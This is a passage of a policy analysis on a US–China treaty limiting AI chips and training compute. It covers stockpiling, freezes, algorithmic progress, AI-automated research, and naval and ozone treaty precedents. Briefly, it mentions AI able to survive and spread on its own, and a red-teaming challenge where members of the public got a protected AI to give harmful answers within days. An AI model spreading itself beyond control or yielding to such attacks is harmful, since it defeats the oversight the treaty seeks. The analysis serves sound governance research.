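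A rush to buy AI chips would favor the United States. At the 2025 rate, factories would make about 6.5 million H100-equivalents in six months, more than three times China's stock. Most would go to American companies, which have the money and face no export controls at home. If a treaty set its reference date six months in the future, China's share would probably fall, as B's does in the table when only A doubles. So China would have good reason to insist on a past date, or on a halt to American purchases during the talks.

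The two governments could, for example, use the ratio of American to Chinese chips on June 30, 2026. That date was four weeks before employees of the leading AI companies published their open letter about pacing AI. It was also the end of the quarter for many companies, so their accounts would help inspectors. Suppose the ratio was then 10 to 1, but by the day of signing the United States had 24 million chips and China had 2 million. The United States could restore the old ratio by idling 4 million chips. It could instead let China buy another 400,000, which would be far cheaper but would require an exception to export controls.

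Deadlines already affect this market even without a treaty, as the rush by Chinese companies to rent chips abroad in November suggests.

Stockpiles are also easier to hide than working data centres. Chips in a warehouse use no electricity and give off no heat, so satellites and power records would reveal little about them. A company could also store processors and memory separately and assemble them later. Hughes's proposed ban on making ship parts early addressed the same tactic, and an AI treaty would need to count major components as well as finished chips.

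A rush could also happen as an agreement nears its end. Finke warns that if developers are confident a fixed-term limit will lapse, they can spend its last months preparing to expand. The treaty might have to restrict those preparations too.

### Models trained before a freeze

If a treaty caps new training, a developer has a reason to finish its largest runs before the cap takes effect. With ten weeks' notice, as in 1958, a million H100s at half their top speed could do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 3,000 times the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴. Anthropic has already delayed its next model, but if it expected a cap in the spring, it would have a strong reason not to delay further.

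The resulting model would remain usable under the freeze, because Scher and colleagues want people to keep access to current AI. Their limit on post-training would restrict how far a developer could improve an old model, but the owner could still run thousands of copies for research or military planning. The owner could also train small, permitted models on the large one's answers, passing some of the large model's ability to new systems.

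Proving that an AI model has been destroyed is much harder than proving that a ship has. In 1924 the *Mutsu* and its sister ship sank an obsolete battleship in Tokyo Bay to comply with the Washington treaty, and anyone could see that it was gone. An AI model is a set of files that fits on a few hard drives, so its owner can delete one copy in front of inspectors and secretly keep another.

A treaty could control use instead, because a stored copy of a model does nothing until someone runs it on chips. Inspectors might be able to check which models were running at large data centres, but not on a small hidden cluster. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites, have just enough memory to hold a trillion-parameter model in a compact format. But they could serve only a small team, so they would barely change the balance between states unless that team made a major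 discovery.

Negotiators have several ways to treat existing models:

| Rule | Effect on the rush | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Allow every model trained before the treaty starts | Rewards large runs finished just in time | Fixes the leader's advantage in place |
| Allow only models trained by a past date | Makes later runs worthless for permitted use | Developers may backdate new models |
| Ban the use of all models above a certain size | Makes early runs worthless for permitted use | Takes away AI that people already rely on |
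| Let both sides use each other's models | Lets the rival benefit from a last-minute run | Hands over commercial and military secrets |

A past starting date looks the most practical. Outsiders know roughly when publicly sold models were released. For unreleased models, a developer could register a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files. The code doesn't reveal the model, but the developer can later use it to prove that it had exactly those files on the day of registration. Fingerprints have to be registered before they are needed, so it would help if companies started now.

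The rule would hurt the state with the best unreleased models, which is probably the United States. American negotiators could ask to keep those models for safety research in monitored data centres. China would want the right to test them, or at least to confirm that nobody was using them to develop weapons.

### Whether a lead gives leverage

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that the United States must be able to threaten throttling to get China to accept a deal. The 1921 naval talks offer some support. After the First World War, Britain cancelled three large warships, hoping the United States would slow down as well. Erik Goldstein and John Maurer show that the American programme went ahead anyway, and within about two years the British government reluctantly concluded that it would have to build too. France, which had no large programme to give up, demanded a battleship quota equal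 to Japan's and had to back down.

But American shipbuilding did not produce an agreement by itself either. President Wilson had wanted a strong navy partly for leverage in talks with Britain, but the two countries failed to reach a naval deal in 1919. For the next two years, the building programme mainly gave Britain and Japan reasons to build too. It became useful in diplomacy when Hughes offered to scrap it.

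Chip controls have had a similarly mixed record. In 2025 the United States again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weakened AI chip, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. The controls had strengthened China's wish to rely on its own suppliers, so relaxing them earned less goodwill than American officials might have hoped. That autumn, however, the United States suspended a new rule that extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and magnets. Each side had imposed its measure only weeks earlier, before anyone depended on it. The main American controls on advanced chips stayed in place.

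Chinese companies clearly still want Nvidia's chips, so the controls probably give Washington real leverage for now, but it will shrink as Huawei improves.

A lead in chips would be more useful as a bargaining tool if the reference date were in the past. The United States could still threaten to keep building if the talks failed, but it could not turn the extra chips into a larger quota. If the date were in the future, chips bought to put pressure on China would also raise the American quota, so the United States would have less reason to trade them away.

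## Whether algorithmic progress undoes a frozen balance

Even if two states keep to their chip quotas, better algorithms can shift the balance between them. How far it shifts depends on how quickly each state improves its algorithms and how much the two learn from each other.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine hardware and methods in one quantity, effective compute:

E = C × A

C is physical compute, either the amount used in one training run or a state's whole stock. A is algorithmic efficiency, which is how many times more compute an older reference method would need for the same result. A state with a million chips and an A of 4 can train a model that would take four million chips with the reference method.

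For two states, the balance is

E₁ / E₂ = (C₁ / C₂) × (A₁ / A₂).

Equal caps set C₁/C₂ to 1, so the balance depends only on how good each side's methods are. Under an unequal quota, the advantage is the ratio of chips multiplied by the ratio of how good the methods are. If state 1 has five chips for every three of state 2's, and methods twice as good, its advantage is 3.3 to 1, compared with 1.7 to 1 if their methods were equal.

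Suppose both sides' efficiency doubles every h months, and state 2 reaches each level L months after state 1. Then

A₁ / A₂ = 2^(L/h).

A seven-month lead gives an advantage of about 1.8 to 1 if h is 8 months, and about 5 to 1 if h is 3 months. The smaller advantage is slightly greater than the one the Washington treaty gave the American navy over Japan's.

The gap stays the same as long as the lead in months and the pace of progress do. It grows if the lead gets longer, or if progress speeds up for both sides while the lead stays the same. It also grows if one side improves faster than the other. If two states start level, and one triples its efficiency every year while the other quadruples it, the faster state will be 4.2 times as efficient after five years.

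The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly seven months, but some of that lag may come from hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together these would multiply effective compute by about 13 in a year, or about 4.5 in seven months. If American developers put 4.5 times as much physical compute into their best models as Chinese developers do, that alone would explain the lag, and equal caps would remove it. Data on training compute has been scarce since 2024, so outsiders can't tell how much of the American lead would remain under equal caps.

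### How fast methods improve

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how performance depended on model size, training data and date. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a roughly 22,000-fold reduction over the whole period. Ho's summary of the study says that growth in compute still mattered more than algorithmic progress.

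The original estimate was based on the assumption that all developers had equally good techniques at any one time, which Anson Ho has since called clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could have made progress look as much as nine times faster than it was. But other estimates agree fairly well with the original. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists three from different sources, with halving times of 6, 7½ and 8 months.

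In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also from February 2026, Ho's own best guess is now much faster, at a tenfold gain a year once post-training is included. Ho gives an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho thinks much of this gain comes from better training data, which developers now filter heavily, generate with other models or buy from specialist suppliers. A limit on chips would not stop a rich state from outspending its rival on data.

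MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked only at models that reached some level of ability with less training compute than any earlier model. Among those from 2023 to 2025, the compute required for a given level of ability fell 16-fold a year on the median trend. A weighted average, using weights the author chose by judgement, gave 60-fold.

These two figures measure how few resources developers need to match an earlier model, perhaps by training on its answers. They don't show that the leader's methods improve 60-fold a year, so putting them into the gap formula would probably exaggerate the leader's advantage. They are better evidence that followers can catch up.

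For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained their own small language models instead of relying on published ones. They removed modern features one at a time and measured how much more compute each model then needed to reach the same score. Most features made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted total of 21.7 times, but the complete modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as one based on the LSTM, the design that came before the transformer.

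They also trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. The transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data accounted for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For very small training runs, the total gain may have been only 20 times, which is less than the gain from better hardware over a decade. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same research for a rate of 1.5 times a year at small scale.

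| Estimate | Gain per year | Doubling time | Value of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 1.5× | 21 months | 1.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large training runs | 2.1× | 11 months | 1.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | 8 months | 1.8× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | 3.8× |
| MIRI, median (catching up) | 16× | 3 months | 5× |
| MIRI, weighted average (catching up) | 60× | 2 months | 11× |

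At the slower rates of algorithmic progress, negotiators could treat a seven-month lead as one more source of error in a compute ratio they already can't measure exactly. At Epoch AI's rate, the same lead would matter more than the difference between a five-to-three quota and a five-to-two quota.

### Gains that depend on scale

If better methods pay off mainly in large training runs, a freeze on compute should slow progress in methods as well. Epoch AI reports that in experiments the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If gains grow with scale in this way, it also matters whether the quotas are equal, because the same method would help the state with the larger quota more.

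Suppose one state can put ten times as much compute into a training run as its rival. If the trend held, its advantage would be 10 to 1 while both used LSTMs and about 26 to 1 once both had switched to transformers, measured by the compute an LSTM would have needed to perform as well. The state with more chips would gain more from the new method unless both were held to equal caps on training runs.

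Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case that amounts to E = C × min(A, C), where E is effective compute, C is physical compute and A is the level of algorithmic progress. Better methods help only until A reaches C, so freezing C limits effective compute to C². Two states with equal caps would both end up at that limit, and any gap between them would close.

They also suggest why real methods might not behave like this. Developers may have found techniques that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and under a cap they would have good reason to look for techniques that suit small ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise argues that some improvements don't depend on scale, so researchers could still improve their models even if the world's total compute were frozen.

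Researchers disagree about how much past algorithmic progress depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider it proven that most of it favoured large training runs. Ho and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in their 2024 data and found it negligible. Epoch AI takes the newer experiments seriously but points out that the largest used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying their results to the biggest models means extrapolating by five orders of magnitude. A freeze on chips would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat without stopping it.

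### Why a cap could widen the gap

A state with more researchers, more compute for experiments and better AI research assistants should find new methods faster. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) raise this as a problem with capping inputs such as the compute used in each training run. The state with more chips overall can run more AI researchers, whose discoveries lead to better AI researchers. A limit on total compute would weaken this process but not end it.

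Secrecy could widen the gap. Companies that compete for customers have to release their models, and rivals can study them. A government that wanted an advantage under a treaty might keep its best methods in a classified programme, where a lead of seven months could grow to several years.

A cap on the size of training runs would leave most research compute unrestricted. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and training models the company did not release. Chinese companies seem to divide their compute similarly.

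Discovering new algorithms may not require many chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the original research on each one used. A quarter of them needed almost none. The transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight chips far weaker than today's. A limit of eight H100s per research team would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations.

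Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. This counts against the idea that the side with more chips must pull ahead. But the study leaves out failed experiments, secret methods and later tests of ideas at full scale. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used was also growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in this group would need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, as much as the MIRI draft allows for an entire training run.

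Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experimental compute, using changes in the relative price of the two. Cunningham and colleagues report that the results were inconclusive. If researchers can't make progress without more experiments, a treaty that set equal limits on total compute would also keep the two sides' rates of discovery fairly close, even if one side had many more scientists.

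### When AI does the research

AI that helps improve AI could turn a small lead into a large one, but only if the feedback is strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues measure its strength as the percentage increase in the speed of discovery when efficiency, A, rises by 1 percent and staff and chips stay the same. If discovery speeds up by less than 1 percent, the growth rate of A gradually falls; if it speeds up by more, the growth rate keeps rising even without additional staff or chips. The gap formula describes the borderline case, in which efficiency doubles at a steady rate.

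Suppose two states have equal and fixed numbers of chips and researchers, and no ideas pass between them. At the start, state 1's methods are twice as good as state 2's, which are improving about 2.7-fold a year. The table shows how A₁/A₂ changes.

| Strength of feedback | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
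| 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 7.1 |

A freeze lets the follower slowly catch up if AI only weakly speeds up further algorithmic progress, but if this feedback is strong, the balance collapses within a few years even though both sides obey the treaty.

Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to estimate roughly how close AI progress is to sustaining itself. They calculate that this would happen if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic said that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so this comes to about 9 percent a point.

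The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true return even further below the threshold. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising.

Other recent measurements also show AI doing more of the research:

- When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.
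- OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.
- Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, added very-high-effort code on 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

A 2026 report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes a comparison in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the humans by 23 percent.

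It is still unclear whether all this has made AI itself improve faster. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent speed-up as of August. All these measurements come from American companies, so they don't show whether China is falling behind in AI-led research.

### Why the gap could close

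A state can benefit from methods it didn't discover. Employees change jobs, researchers publish papers, and developers can distil a rival's models by training their own on the answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model made this way, which kept 97 percent of the original model's ability and took 3 percent as much compute to train. A state that can use its rival's models can therefore catch up without learning how the rival trained them.

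Open-weight models, which anyone can download, spread abilities more directly. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that smaller open-weight models often match expensive private ones within a year.

Neither route works if the follower can't use the model. The Institute for Progress wants American agencies to help companies stop foreign developers from distilling their models, because a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated research. That may be sensible without a treaty, but if the United States had agreed to equal caps to reassure China, blocking distillation would tend to increase the one advantage that the caps leave in place.

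Diminishing returns could also make the same gap in effective compute matter less over time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer that spends $1,000 on every model with one whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows 3.6-fold a year. They use a standard formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

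Here C stands for effective compute, so both developers benefit from better chips and methods. The bigger spender's advantage peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because further gains in compute reduce its model's loss by less and less.

The same formula applies to two states with equal caps. If state 2 has 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute and state 1's methods are five times as good, state 1's loss is 0.045 lower than state 2's. Once both sides' methods have improved a hundredfold, the same fivefold gap makes state 1's loss only 0.022 lower.

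The evidence from actual models is mixed. *Meek Models* found that the gap in test scores between the best models and those available at a fixed low price shrank quickly, but that the gap seemed to stay constant or grow when the comparison used models of a fixed size. The paper also leaves open whether its argument applies to models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, since these can go beyond imitating human text.

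Fogelson and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, later showed that the conclusion depends on how one measures ability. Any score with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, eventually converges. A score without a maximum generally converges only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which is itself extremely slow. In their example, a software engineer who wants AI to complete a fixed type of task reliably will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one, while an engineer who wants AI to take on the longest task it can will always benefit from the better model.

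Rival states often need AI that is better than their opponent's. A hospital may only need a system that reads scans accurately, and loses nothing if a foreign hospital has a slightly better one. But an air defence system has to beat the attacker's AI, so it has to improve whenever the attacker's AI does. Fogelson and colleagues list performance at games, where results also depend on the opponent, among the measures on which a lead can last. Two states' AI systems could therefore score the same on every fixed test while one state still had a clear military advantage.

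At present, the evidence that algorithmic progress erodes a lead looks stronger than the evidence that it widens one. Followers copy quickly, many discoveries have needed little compute, and the feedback from AI research seems too weak for a leader to pull away. That could change if AI did most AI research and the leading state kept its best models to itself.

### Restricting research as well as compute

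The research restrictions in the MIRI draft are meant to control A directly. Scher and colleagues want them to be narrow, but say they might later have to cover more areas. If the restrictions worked, neither side's methods would improve, so the leader would keep whatever advantage in methods it had when the treaty began, just as a freeze on chips preserves an advantage in hardware.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) argues that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. It also explains why these restrictions would be hard to enforce. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A state might have to open its classified programmes to a rival's inspectors to show that they included no forbidden research. And interviewing scientists would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

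Small experiments are another problem. The MIRI draft allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and eight would have been enough for about half of Barnett's 36 innovations. Gundlach and colleagues found, somewhat reassuringly, that the most valuable methods may look unimpressive at small scale. A hidden team might find such a method but would need a large data centre to learn how good it was.

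Restrictions also have a major downside, since better AI could speed up economic growth and help to cure diseases. The Institute for Progress would prefer governments to identify the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to shift staff and compute towards safety research or putting existing AI to use. The institute says AI might still improve much faster under this policy than it does today. The policy could therefore make AI safer without doing much to preserve a balance between states.

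Aarne and Petrie suggest sharing the results of research instead of restricting it. The leader would let its rival run the leader's best models on secure chips. The chips would prevent the rival from copying the models and the leader from withdrawing them. Both sides would then have equally capable AI even if one had much better methods. The arrangement is hard to enforce without a trusted third party to hold the models, and a leader that had spent heavily on a discovery would have little reason to agree unless it was paid or feared something worse.

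### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

In an August paper, Barnett asks whether governments would still be able to restrain AI if they wanted to in the future. Barnett assumes they would cap training runs, monitor data centres and restrict research, much as in the MIRI draft, and identifies 15 developments that could make this plan fail, judging how easily governments could reverse each one.

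| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI that need far less training compute; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of AI that can survive and spread on its own |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training spread across many small sites; failure of research restrictions; public dependence on AI; a less favourable world order |
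| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspections; weak deterrence |

Algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse because people can't unlearn a method. Barnett cites estimates that it reduces the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the high end, the compute needed to train a dangerous model would fall a hundredfold in less than 14 months. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but eventually someone could train such a model on a cluster too small to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, limits on compute would probably be useless.

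The developments can also make each other worse. Losing track of chips matters more if developers can link many small sites into one large training run. A model that can do AI research may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so once it exists, developers could run it on a hidden cluster to develop better methods.

Nobody knows in advance which model or discovery will make restraint impossible, so Barnett recommends that governments act early, with measures that would not stop AI development. They would track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor chips, follow AI capabilities at home and abroad, and exchange information with rivals.

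The classification is based on Barnett's judgement rather than measurement, and Barnett helped write the MIRI draft. A treaty meant only to preserve a balance could also survive developments that would ruin a safety agreement, because it can tolerate better methods as long as both sides have them. But if small hidden clusters became powerful enough, even an accurate count of each state's large data centres would be a poor measure of its strength. Most of the recommendations concern hardware, and only tracking capabilities and exchanging information would help either state judge how good the other's methods were.

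## Raising, lowering and ending the limits

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs permits stronger models every year, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. A ratio of installed chips stays effective for longer. If both sides' methods improve together, a five-to-three ratio preserves the balance between them, although the small clusters that inspectors ignore become more powerful and an outsider may start to catch up. A limit can also become unnecessary, for example if researchers learn how to make powerful AI safe.

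Negotiators could write later changes into the treaty as a schedule of dates and numbers, or as a formula that recalculates the limit from some measurement. An escalator clause would let a party exceed its limit when a stated event occurs, such as a build-up by a non-party. Negotiators could also let a technical body change the numbers, or leave the limit alone and hold a new conference in a few years.

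### A cap that falls on a schedule

A falling threshold is a compute cap that drops over time to offset algorithmic progress. To hold effective compute constant, the cap has to fall as fast as efficiency rises. If efficiency doubles every eight months, the cap after t months is

cap = 10²⁴ × 2^(−t/8) FLOP.

After four years, efficiency has doubled six times and the cap is 64 times lower.

| Years after signing | Cap (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach the cap | Cluster that needs two years to reach it |
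|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²³ | 8½ months | 5.7 H100s |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 3 months | 2 H100s |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1 month | 0.7 of an H100 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²² | 11 days | 0.25 of an H100 |

The times are based on a calculation by Scher and colleagues that 16 H100s could do 10²² FLOP in about a week. Their draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. After four years, keeping the same two-year margin would require monitoring any hardware more powerful than a quarter of an H100, which is less computing power than one high-end gaming card has.

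There seems to be no public count of AI clusters by size, so the number of extra sites can only be guessed. If 1,000 sites in a country have more than 16 H100s, and each halving of the size limit doubles the number of sites above it, inspectors would have to watch about 2,800 sites after one year, 8,000 after two and 64,000 after four. Once the limit covered gaming computers, the actual number could reach the millions.

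Small sites are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. They suggest the limit for unmonitored clusters might have to drop to 8 H100s, but that would offset only eight months of progress. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

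The change would also affect legitimate developers. If the MIRI draft's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP also fell 64-fold, one H100 could reach it in two days and a university group with 16 could reach it in under three hours, so student projects would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

These developers would lose nothing in principle, because a smaller run with the latest methods would produce a model as good as before, but a laboratory still using four-year-old methods would have only a sixty-fourth of the effective compute it started with. The usual efficiency estimates also come from language models, and methods in other fields, such as weather forecasting, may improve more slowly. The treaty would therefore need more exemptions every year.

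A schedule can also assume the wrong rate of efficiency growth. If it assumes a doubling every eight months but efficiency actually grows tenfold a year, developers will have 12.5 times as much effective compute after two years as the negotiators intended. If the assumed and actual rates are swapped, developers will have only 8 percent of the intended amount.

A formula would avoid the forecast, but someone would have to measure progress. For example, a joint team could train a standard model every six months and record how much compute it needed to reach a fixed score. If it needed a quarter of the original amount, the cap would fall to a quarter of its original level. But the team could use only the methods it knew about, and a state with a secret method would have an extra reason to hide it, since disclosure would lower the cap. The team might also miss gains that appear only in large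 training runs.

Raising or lowering caps by a schedule or formula does not close an existing gap in methods, because the side with better methods can do more under any cap, high or low.

### How the naval limits rose

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. Article 21 therefore let any of the three exceed its tonnage limits if it thought an outsider's new ships materially affected its security. According to the treaty text on NavWeaps, that country had to tell the other two how much more tonnage it needed and why, but did not need their consent. The other two could then increase their own tonnage proportionately.

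Applied to chips, this rule preserves the ratio between the two sides but not the gap. If the quotas are 100 and 50, and the smaller party claims 10 more because of an outsider, the larger party may add 20. The ratio stays two to one, but the gap grows from 50 to 60. American officials never settled whether they could answer another party's extra light cruisers with heavy ones. An AI treaty would raise a similar question if one side added chips suited to running models and the other wanted to respond with chips suited to training them.

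Britain invoked the clause on July 15, 1936, to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000, according to Papers Past's *Japan's Excess of Submarines*. Time's *Japan Sub Sea Lord* attributed the move to German rearmament, while Gisborne Times' *British Navy* (1936), reporting Japanese reactions, attributed it to submarine building in Europe. The United States replied that it must "very reluctantly" do the same, and Japan announced it would keep surplus destroyers and submarines to match, as New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reported.

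In December, Britain considered using the clause again to keep five old cruisers. Sir Samuel Hoare, the navy minister, told Parliament that the worsening international situation made this a bad time to scrap serviceable ships. Hansard (1936) records that the United States had said it would not object. By then the American government was suggesting that Japan invoke Article 21. A memorandum by the State Department officials Turner and Dooman shows that Japan was ready to invoke it for its extra submarines.

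Article 21 let a navy exceed its limits only in response to new construction by a country not bound by them, but in practice navies were invoking it out of general alarm. None of the three navies had much incentive to insist on the wording. They had to meet the tonnage limits by December 31, 1936, the day the treaty expired, so they would have been scrapping ships to meet limits that were about to end.

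The United States, Britain and France had signed a replacement treaty that March. It dropped the limits on total tonnage but kept limits on individual ships. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows that battleship guns were limited to 14 inches, but that the limit would rise to 16 if any of the Washington powers failed to accept the lower figure by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit went up without further negotiation.

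Navy General Board points out that the 35,000-ton limit on battleships did not rise automatically. Under Article 25, a party could exceed it if a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the treaty's limits. The parties first had to consult each other on keeping any increase small. After three months, each could go ahead unless they had agreed otherwise.

Japan, which was outside the treaty, worried its members and would not say what it was building. In a telegram of March 8, 1938, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship (Hull 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom*). The Americans thought Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances, would be legally safer, but the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom*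 shows that they agreed to use Article 25 and proposed to cite Japan's refusal to give information.

Hull wanted no upper limit. On June 30 the United States, Britain and France settled on 45,000 tons. Hansard (1938) records that Duff Cooper, Britain's navy minister, told the Commons this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the parties could agree on. Britain planned to stay at 40,000 for the time being. Evening Post's *Japan Not Replying* (1938) reported that Japan did not intend even to answer the British and American notes. The suspicion was correct, as Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, the previous November.

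An AI escalator clause that required proof of an outsider's build-up could fail in the same way, since stored chips are easier to hide than battleships. But if secrecy alone could trigger the clause, a party that already wanted to expand could nearly always find an excuse. A better trigger might be a stated number of chips delivered to the outsider, which the parties could estimate from manufacturers' records.

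### How the ozone limits fell

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, became stricter over time. It originally required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. The parties try to agree on adjustments by consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. An adjustment binds even those that voted against it, and governments don't have to ratify it. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

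The cuts to CFCs became easier to accept as manufacturers found substitutes, and a country that gave up CFCs faster than its neighbour didn't become militarily weaker. AI developers have no comparable substitute for compute, and rivals would examine every cut for its effect on the balance of power. Majority voting also can't work between two states. If other countries had votes, China would expect America's partners to outvote it.

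### Finke's conditions for relaxing a limit

Finke surveyed earlier agreements on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer. None sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their terms on ending mostly cover how a dissatisfied state can leave.

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit by four criteria. Finke ranks accuracy highest, meaning how well a condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to game it. The others, in descending order, are how much sovereignty the condition leaves the parties, whether they can verify that it has been met, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully. For this ranking, Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

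| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One shared worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Better preparedness for AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
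| Conditions that the parties set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It scores best on accuracy but is difficult to turn into a test. In an experiment Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty with the first result as its condition would have relaxed its limits too soon.

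Some of the other conditions would be easy to exploit. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could stage AI incidents. If the limits could end only after a particular state joined a global AI project, that state could keep them in force by staying out.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

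Finke's proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states committed to research on the ozone layer and left binding limits to a later protocol. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would apply the limits from the start and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them. This is a sensible way to begin before a scientific argument is settled. But a party that expects to win a race could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to expire.

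Finke's conditions are mainly about whether AI has become safer. Parties to a treaty meant to prevent a power shift also have to consider how a higher limit would affect the balance between them. If state A has a million H100s and state B has 100,000, and each runs all its chips at half speed for 100 days, B can train a system with about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and A can train one with ten times as much. Both could reach any cap up to B's maximum, though B would have to divert a much larger share of its chips from other work. If the cap rose above B's maximum, only A could use the extra allowance. The parties might therefore agree that AI had become safe enough for a higher cap and still disagree about whether to raise it.

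### How much notice to require

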